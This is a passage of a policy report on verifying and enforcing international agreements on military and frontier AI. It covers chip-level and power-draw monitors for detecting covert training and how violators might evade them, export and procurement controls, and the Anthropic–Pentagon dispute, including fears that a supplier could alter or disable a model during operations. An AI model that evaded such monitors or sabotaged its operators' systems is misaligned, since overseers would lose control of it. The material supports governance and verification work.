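Autonomous weapons combine features of missiles and cyber tools. Inspectors could count drones in a warehouse, but a software update the next day could remove the step in which an operator approves each attack. Inspectors would therefore need repeated access to the software, which may reveal what the drone classifies as a tank and how confident that classification must be before it fires. This information would be extremely useful to an enemy, so Türkiye's insistence in the CCW talks that nobody should have to share source code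 reflects a reasonable military concern, even if Türkiye also has other motives.

### Proposals for checking AI training

The largest AI systems are easier to observe than a drone's software, at least while companies are building them. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it little by little. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of manufacturers.

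*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could use these facts. The working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and covers computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre's declarations are accurate and that the declared work follows the rules. They would also have to confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

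Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a weakness in one would not ruin the whole system.

| Layer | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its activity for confidential analysis | States may distrust the maker, and insecure chips might need replacing |
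| Network taps | Separate devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure physical signals such as power use, and inspectors re-run some of the declared work | Inspectors need a trusted computing centre for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
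| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

Several modest layers could add up to a strong one. If three independent layers each had a 20% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is more than the 40% needed in the numerical example. But this calculation assumes that the layers are independent. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on people's willingness to talk, so both might fail in a country where everyone is afraid of the government.

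The layers that rely on people could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technical parts did not exist or had not been seriously tested when they wrote. They also warn that verification could leak sensitive information or concentrate power, which is one reason they would exempt smaller computing projects.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, had earlier tried to estimate how soon such methods could be ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building.

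Other methods would take longer. Engineers might need less than two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks that chip's activity. Limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips would need only minor changes to existing equipment. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but have a slow connection to the outside. They could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in training a large model. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the remaining methods to require years of research.

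They remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is probably true, but it brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Letting an inspector into the building may reveal more about a company's methods than a sealed device would, so the verification methods that are ready soonest may also be the hardest for states to accept.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found a similar gap after sorting 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Physical inspection, power monitoring and trade data analysis are usable now. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and methods for proving how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

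### What researchers have tested

The clearest test so far used an analogue sensor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. The detection software learned only from permitted activity, such as answering users' requests or sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

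The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This result depends on inspectors having sound recordings of the permitted work for comparison. It also comes from a small experiment on a model with 168 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the most advanced models have hundreds of billions or more and run on thousands of chips.

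Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising one kind of work on one chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, but limit it much more if inspectors can re-run the declared work. Sensors will therefore probably supplement inspectors' access rather than replace it.

Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all the data that passes through it. Hashes are short codes that come out differently if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. They could later choose some at random and require the operator to send the matching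 data to a secure facility, which would compare it with the work the operator declared without showing it to the inspectors.

Random checks can be efficient. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design covers only what passes through the monitored cables, so someone would still have to guard the building.

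Some security features are already common in commercial chips because companies want to protect their customers' data. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government, which is the threat that matters for a treaty.

### What full monitoring would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also drafted a treaty that shows how much access a strict regime would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴.

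Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. A cluster that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and medium-sized companies. The limit is strict even by the draft's own standards. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper threshold, though less than three weeks to reach the lower one.

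Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Governments would look for undeclared chips by following supply chains, studying power consumption, protecting whistleblowers and carrying out challenge inspections. The draft would also restrict research that could produce more capable AI with less computing, partly because such research could make the thresholds useless.

Scher and colleagues accept that the checks might leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They think the danger of human extinction makes restraint worth far more than the 15 in the numerical example, so states should tolerate exposing valuable secrets. A government that considers the danger remote will value restraint less. Better technology can reduce how much inspections reveal, but it cannot settle this disagreement about the danger.

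Technical studies often leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not assess them. It also covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary consumer chips could be used to break an agreement. This gap matters little for training a giant model, but more for a small model that helps a drone recognise a vehicle.

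### Letting states prove their own compliance

A state may want to show that it is keeping a promise even when it has no treaty partner to send inspectors. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes an approach called "demonstrative verification" for this situation. The state makes a precise promise, publishes a procedure for proving compliance, and relies on evidence that outsiders can collect, such as commercial satellite images.

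Their main example is a country with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100 of them. It would prove this as follows:

1. The country publishes the location of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash of each entry. The hashes do not reveal the locations, but the country can no longer change the list without others noticing.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers chooses an entry. Patton and Podvig suggest a service run by the University of Chile or the EuroMillions lottery.
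4. The country reveals which silo the entry refers to. About a day later, it opens that silo for satellites to see.

According to Patton and Podvig, a day's notice is too short for a country to remove a missile. The country would also give away very little, revealing only 20 empty silos in ten years.

If the country had actually loaded 150 silos, at least 50 of the 200 entries on its list would be false, so each demonstration would have a 25% chance of exposing it. The two demonstrations held each year would together have a chance of 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. This is slightly higher than the 40% in the numerical example and doesn't require foreign inspectors to enter the country.

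The report applies the same idea to stored nuclear weapons and to satellites. A state could place barriers and radar reflectors outside a weapons store, so that satellites would detect it if anyone moved them. It could also announce what a new satellite is for and publish its orbit. Other states can compare the announced purpose with how the satellite moves, though the announcement alone does not prove that purpose.

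Patton and Podvig outline field experiments for these ideas but do not report any results. Some history supports the more basic point that states can sometimes establish compliance without a treaty. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each promised to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, but made no arrangements for checking. Outsiders can be sure that the United States did so because its military plans and purchases are fairly public, but they are less sure about Russia.

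Demonstrations work best for things visible in satellite images. The report does not apply them to AI, but a government might use one to show that a large data centre was idle, perhaps by letting outsiders measure its heat output. However, satellite images cannot show whether a drone's software requests permission from an operator.

### Checking weapons in use

Most of the technical work on AI verification has little bearing on autonomous weapons. A model that recognises vehicles from a drone's camera may need far less computing than the lower threshold in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Once it is trained, an army can copy it onto thousands of drones, each with its own small chip. Inspectors could monitor every large data centre and still not know how those drones choose their targets.

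Checks on data centres would cover some military uses of AI. Defence companies work with the developers of the largest models on software for planning and command, so a limit on training such models would affect armies too, but only by restraining AI in general. To check that an army did not use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, inspectors would need to see what the army asked it to do, and military planning is among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

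Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States see a more basic obstacle. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they argue that nuclear verification works because experts from different countries can take the same physical measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. They give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked alike from outside. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

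AI has no equivalent measurement that shows in advance whether a system will behave dangerously. Some researchers study a model's internal workings to try to explain its behaviour, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods provide evidence that all experts would accept. They compare the problem with biological weapons, where governments and companies both have a stake, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the work is dual-use. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

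Their argument is strong on how a system will behave, but it applies less well to training. Kimpson's probe takes a physical measurement that anyone with the same equipment could repeat. Inspectors could likewise use the neutron count to identify which missile they were looking at, but not to tell whether the Soviet Union would ever launch it. Negotiators on AI might make more progress by choosing rules they can check by measurement, such as a limit on the number of chips in a facility, even if those rules only partly address their concerns.

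Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the amount of computing predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally. They propose research to test this and to study limits on computing for military AI. They may be right about systems that help generals plan a war, but that seems less likely for small drones, which can kill people with quite simple software.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018), a group of experts that favours a ban on autonomous weapons, is more hopeful about verification. It would let a defensive system fire automatically only when a human could not react in time, and never at people. ICRAC argues that if such exceptions are narrow and clearly defined, they "do not pose particularly difficult challenges for verification". Clear exceptions would help, because an inspector could compare a ship's missile defences with the list of permitted systems,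 and any automatic attack on a person would be a violation. But after most attacks, the inspector would still need to find out whether a human had approved the target. ICRAC also acknowledges that armies could easily break these limits and might gain from doing so, so it wants strong compliance measures.

Investigators could answer part of that question with reliable records. An army might keep them without publishing military secrets by adapting Patton and Podvig's method for silos. Whenever a drone attacked, the army could publish a hash of the record showing what the sensors detected and what the operator did. If others later disputed the attack, an agreed investigator could examine the full record and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since. The hash would not prove that the original record was true, and an army at war might refuse to publish even the hash. The CCW talks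 give little reason for optimism, since states there could not agree even to require that autonomous weapons be traceable.

Another option is to limit what armies do with their weapons and watch for the effects, as countries can with destructive anti-satellite tests. This avoids most of the difficulty with secret software, but it can reveal a violation only after it has caused harm. The effects are also less clear for autonomous weapons than for anti-satellite tests, because the damage does not show whether a human approved the strike.

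Observers might still detect a pattern of violations even if they could rarely prove any one of them. Suppose that witnesses, captured drones and leaked documents together give a 5% chance of exposing any one forbidden attack. If a state gains 20 from cheating, the loss would have to be 400 to deter it from a single attack. But if the attacks were independent, the chance of exposing at least one of 20 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so an army that used such weapons every week would struggle to keep it secret for long.

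## Whether military misuse of civilian technology can be prevented

Monitoring can show what a state is doing with technology it already has, but preventing misuse has to start earlier, while the technology is still with a company, laboratory or dealer. This is difficult for AI because so much of it starts out as civilian technology. Software that picks out vehicles in traffic camera images can do the same for an armed drone, and it may not need any changes.

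### What counts as misuse

Diplomats and companies use the word "misuse" for several different problems:

- an armed group gets hold of a technology, as Islamic State did when it dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Mosul;
- a state uses civilian technology for a purpose it has promised to avoid, such as making nerve agent in a pesticide plant;
- an army uses a product lawfully but against its maker's terms.

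Governments agree most about preventing misuse by armed groups. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups. But the resolution does not cover a drone that finds its own targets and carries an ordinary explosive. The 2024 REAIM Blueprint calls more broadly for keeping harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors", but it does not define the term, so a government could apply it to a rival's army.

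Agreement is harder when a state might be the one misusing the technology, because governments would be restraining themselves. Breaking a company's terms of use violates no international rule, and many defence ministries would not call it misuse. These terms still matter because they may contain the only limits on military use where states have not agreed on any.

### Separate rules for civilian and military AI

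Diplomats mostly deal with civilian and military AI in separate forums. Bruun and colleagues find "a clear separation" between the two within the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies whose mandates cover only non-military uses: a 40-member scientific panel, which reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss cooperation. Diplomats discuss military AI elsewhere, including at the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that these exchanges could grow into a single forum for military AI, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

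Separating civilian from military uses makes some agreements easier. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms for the two civilian bodies without a vote, but that December five states, including Russia and the United States, voted against the resolution that set up the Geneva exchanges.

States also disagree about civilian AI. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI for development. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before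 the real discussions had begun. None of the reported objections concerned the exclusion of military uses, which both sides seem to take for granted.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recitals also exclude systems sold for civilian purposes when someone uses them for military ones, so the act does not cover military misuse of civilian AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, likewise left national defence out of its 2024 convention on AI.

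EU lawmakers excluded military AI from the AI Act because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and because, according to the Act's recitals, international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But the international commitments on military AI rely on each state to do almost all the checking, so the exclusion leaves military misuse to an international system that has barely begun to deal with it.

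The EU separates civilian and military technology less strictly when it promotes AI. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 includes defence among 11 sectors where it wants to speed up adoption. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's usual practice.

Civilian rules do more to prevent misuse by armed groups than by militaries. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models agree to assess whether their products could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. By January 2026 most large American AI companies had signed it, although Meta had refused and xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company had signed. The code can make it harder for a terrorist to get help from a chatbot, but it does not cover a defence ministry's use of the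 same model.

### Four ways to prevent misuse

The table compares four controls that governments and companies already use.

| Control | Who applies it | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a purpose | Each state, and inspectors if a treaty provides them | Materials, equipment and records | Intentions are hard to prove |
| Export controls | The exporting country's government | The item, the buyer and the stated use | Goods can be resold and software copied |
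| Procurement conditions | The defence ministry that buys the product | Test results, and whatever else the contract requires | The buyer can waive its own conditions |
| Suppliers' terms of use | The company that makes the product | Often little once the customer has it | Customers can ignore the terms or buy elsewhere |

#### Bans on a purpose

The general purpose criterion bans any use for a prohibited purpose, so the same chemical can be legal in one factory and illegal in another. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of it in a year reports this to its government, which declares the plant to the OPCW. Parties may not sell the chemical to countries outside the convention.

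Inspectors who visit the larger plants can judge their purpose by comparing the amount of a chemical each plant holds with its customers' orders. A company could account for five tonnes of thiodiglycol with a full order book for ink, but it could not account for 200 tonnes if it had no orders.

The system is weaker against small groups, which may stay below the thresholds. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought its ingredients through front companies, made sarin at its own compound, and released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The convention was not in force at the time, and Japan passed a law against making sarin only after the Tokyo attack. The laws that the convention and Resolution 1540 require would have given the police grounds to act sooner, but only if they had noticed the purchases.

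Quantity is weaker evidence of military purpose in biology, where a small sample can be grown into a large one, and it is no evidence at all for software. An entire army can be supplied from one copy of a program that recognises vehicles, so the number of copies acquired would not look suspicious. A rule that restricts AI according to its purpose would have to rely on other evidence, such as whether someone had connected the program to a weapon, and by then it would be too late to prevent the transfer.

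#### Export controls

Under export controls, a government lists sensitive items, and a company must apply for a licence to sell one abroad. Officials check the buyer and the stated use, and may ask the buyer to sign a promise not to resell the item or put it to military use. Some governments also send officials to visit buyers after delivery. Many countries also have "catch-all" rules, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it will contribute to a weapons programme.

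The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1996, is the main group for coordinating export control lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They decide by consensus, but each issues its own export licences. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, agreement on new items became so difficult that several Western members began adding controls on their own.

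The United States has used export controls most ambitiously for AI. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese military AI. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded with versions just below the limits, which the United States restricted a year later. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for China, but in July it said it would allow them again. Chips suit export controls because few companies can make the best ones. But the restrictions depend heavily on one government's trade policy, as the H20 reversal shows, and China never agreed to them.

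Small chips are much harder to control. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computer sold for use in robots inside a Russian drone designed to search for targets by itself. A dealer can carry hundreds of such devices in a few boxes and sell them through several countries, but a licensing officer sees only the first buyer. Some chip features proposed for verifying AI agreements could help officials trace where large chips end up, but would do little to control parts this cheap.

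Software is even harder to control than physical goods. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download them, and there is no shipment to stop. Foreign customers can also rent computing power from data centres outside their own country without importing chips. Controls on goods are therefore better at slowing the training of very large models than the spread of simple drone software.

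#### Conditions set by the buyer

A defence ministry can examine a product most closely before its soldiers use it. It can write excluded uses into the specification, demand test results from bidders and run its own trials. The contract can also give it access to the system's logs, advance notice of updates and help investigating failures.

Misuse is harder to prevent when armed forces adopt technology quickly. A February study of military AI procurement (SIPRI, 2026) finds that many armed forces are under pressure to buy and expand AI quickly because of strategic competition and the lessons of recent wars. They are working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated stages and trying different ways to get assurance that products are lawful, safe and reliable. Buying in stages can help because a ministry can refuse the next version if the last one failed its tests, but it can also mean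 that soldiers depend on the product before testing is finished.

Smaller countries have less bargaining power with suppliers. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, expects most states to buy or license military AI instead of developing it, and warns that this may make them dependent on their suppliers. A ministry that buys a few dozen systems may be unable to make the supplier disclose how it trained them.

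UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) draws on five regional consultations that Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised with France, Kenya and Pakistan, held before the REAIM summit in A Coruña. The consultations included a tabletop exercise on procurement, which produced data on the supplier assurances that states would prioritise when buying different kinds of military AI. UNIDIR put the answers on a common scale to compare them across regions and types of capability.

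An exercise like this can help buyers agree on a shared list of demands, which would be especially useful to countries with little individual influence over suppliers. But participants in a seminar don't have to give anything up to get the assurances they rank highly. A ministry at war might rank reliability first and still accept an untested system because it would arrive two months sooner.

Procurement conditions also protect the buyer more than anyone else. They can stop a supplier from delivering a faulty weapon, but a ministry that wants to use the product for a prohibited purpose can leave out any condition forbidding that use.

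#### Conditions set by the supplier

Companies can restrict customers through contracts, technical features or a refusal to sell. The Chinese drone maker DJI has tried technical features and a refusal to sell. In 2017 it changed its software to keep its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using them. In April 2022 it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine to keep its products out of combat. Both armies went on using huge numbers of DJI drones, which they bought through dealers and volunteers in other countries.

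A contract alone is a weak safeguard against military misuse. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but anyone could download the weights. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's main research academy, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not recall the downloaded weights.

A supplier has more influence over customers who need its support and future versions of its product, as was the case in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

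### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a model made by the American AI company Anthropic, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for military work were looser than its commercial terms. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place.

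That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" for a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This was also a procurement condition, but it was meant to remove limits.

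Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

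The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

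#### The arguments on each side

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Department objected to a private company holding what Hegseth called "veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly rely on this. Michael also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war. His suspicion grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the model's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's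 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the executive's question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The two sides disagreed more about who should decide on the uses than about the uses themselves. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a promise not to do these things would have restricted the Pentagon little, but it would also have conceded that a supplier could ask for such a promise.

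#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which was inconsistent with treating the company as a saboteur.

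The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under a broader 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, expressing reluctance to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled for the Department by two votes to one. The majority thought the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

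The majority held that the 2018 law covers manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant it to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions on its product. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. In September, Vincent reported that the Department had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by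 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Company rules in place of public ones

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Even if the Department had accepted them, the company could not have enforced them by technical means, read the Department's prompts, or seen directly how it was using the model. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

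The company could have strengthened its limits by monitoring military users or building in a way to shut the model down, but the Department feared those powers. States refuse inspections because of the same trade-off. A supplier that can verify how an army uses its product learns military secrets, and one that can enforce its terms can interfere with operations.

The Washington court said Anthropic did have one technical power, which was to shape Claude's behaviour when training each new version. The Department could not avoid this by keeping an old version, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". But the Department and its cloud providers tested new versions before approving them, so they had a chance to find unwelcome changes. Testing might miss a subtle change, as it might with any company's model.

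A military refused by one company can also buy from another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies can do the job and each has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Companies might do better by acting together, and some OpenAI and Google employees tried to encourage this by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But a government that can exclude a company for refusing gives the others a strong reason to agree.

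Company rules also reflect the company's own priorities. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans but not foreigners, and its terms permitted offensive cyber operations. The strongest part of the Department's case is that nobody elected the people who chose these limits. Companies can change their terms, as Anthropic did when it loosened them for military customers.

Still, for a time the terms limited a major military power in ways no treaty had. Military officials used Claude under those limits for months without treating the limits as a security risk. Developers also know things about their models that generals and diplomats do not, including how the models fail, so their terms are a useful source of ideas for public rules, though a poor replacement for them.

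If Congress or a binding treaty prohibited a use, a clause allowing "all lawful uses" would not permit it, whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic's limits mattered because it thought the law allowed uses that were too dangerous. A law against those uses would have applied to its competitors too, so the Department could not have avoided it by changing suppliers. Enforcing it would still require someone with access to military records, but courts, legislators and inspectors general have a better claim to that access than a software company does.

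### Access for poorer countries

Tighter controls could also keep useful technology from people with no military purpose. Many developing countries see export controls as a way for rich states to protect their lead, and they have made the same complaint about nuclear, chemical and biological technology for decades. The REAIM Blueprint recognises this concern in its paragraph on irresponsible actors, which states that controls "should not undermine equitable access" to the benefits of AI outside the military.

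Restricting civilian technology to prevent military misuse can seriously harm civilians. Under UN sanctions in the 1990s, Iraq struggled to import chlorine and water treatment equipment, partly because some governments worried that weapons makers could use them. Delays in getting chips do less immediate damage than unsafe drinking water, but broad limits on computing power could still hurt hospitals, universities and farmers.

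Supporters of controls can reply that poorer countries also suffer when armed groups obtain weapons, and are often less able to defend themselves. Controls can also allow access under monitoring. Iraq later imported chlorine under the UN's oil-for-food programme, and observers checked that it reached the waterworks. A licensing office could similarly approve a university's order for AI chips on condition that officials may visit the data centre. This would cost more than refusing the order, and the visits would need funding.

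Treaties can make trade easier for countries that accept their rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the sale of certain chemicals to non-members, which gives countries with a chemical industry a reason to join, and its members promise not to maintain restrictions among themselves that would hamper peaceful trade. But the Australia Group, whose members are mostly wealthy exporting countries, keeps additional controls on chemicals. Developing countries have objected both to how strict these controls are and to who writes them.

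The countries that make AI chips currently write most of the rules for AI. Cuba argued during the November vote in the Second Committee that developing countries need a meaningful role in setting these rules. According to EconoTimes, Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

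## What happens when a commitment is broken

Evidence that a state has broken a commitment does not by itself produce a response. Other governments usually have to work through several steps:

1. notice that something has happened;
2. establish the facts, such as which weapon did the damage;
3. attribute the act, meaning establish who carried it out;
4. judge the act against the rule;
5. impose a cost on the violator, or get it to repair the harm.

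These steps do not always happen in order. A government may impose sanctions before anyone has judged whether the act broke a rule, and an army may quietly fix a fault without admitting that anyone was hurt. The table covers five cases and shows who took each step after the event came to light.

| Case | Facts | Attribution | Judgement against the rule | Cost or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Viasat satellite network (2022) | The company and private researchers | The EU, the US, the UK and others | The accusers only | No separate penalty announced with the accusation |
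| Hacking of telecoms companies (public from 2024) | Agencies of 13 countries | The same agencies | Nobody | US sanctions on a Chinese company |
| Russia's biological weapons complaint (2022) | Nobody neutral | Russia, which accused the US and Ukraine | No agreement | None |
| Chemical attacks in Syria | OPCW fact-finding mission | OPCW investigation team | OPCW member states | Five years without a vote, and limits on chemical sales |
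| School strike in Minab (2026) | A UN mission, while a US inquiry stayed unpublished | The UN mission | The UN mission, under the laws of war only | Changes to targeting software |

### The tools available

A victim's options depend partly on whether the broken commitment was binding. A state that breaks a binding rule incurs state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, set out what this entails in articles completed in 2001. The state must stop the violation and make full reparation by restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. Breaking a voluntary norm creates none of these duties, unless the same act also breaks a binding rule.

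A state harmed by another state's unlawful act can take countermeasures. These are steps that would normally be illegal, such as suspending obligations under a trade treaty, meant to push the other state back into compliance. They must be proportionate, cannot involve force and have to end when the violation does. They are risky when the evidence is weak, because a state that targets the wrong country has itself broken the law. Governments disagree about whether third countries may join in. Estonia thinks they may, to help the victim of a cyberattack, while France has rejected the idea. A small country with little trade to suspend would gain most from the Estonian view.

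When a state breaks a voluntary commitment, other governments can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as naming the violator, expelling its diplomats or refusing to do business with it. In September 2022 Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran after blaming it for a cyberattack on government services. Governments can also impose many sanctions, such as freezing a hacker's assets, without finding that anyone broke a norm.

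Criminal liability falls on individuals. To try someone, a court needs a suspect, jurisdiction and evidence that it can use openly. American prosecutors have charged many Russian and Chinese hackers who will probably never stand trial, but the charges put evidence on record and make it risky for the accused to travel. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try war crimes, but generally only if the suspect is a national of a member state, the crime took place in a member state, or the UN Security Council referred the case.

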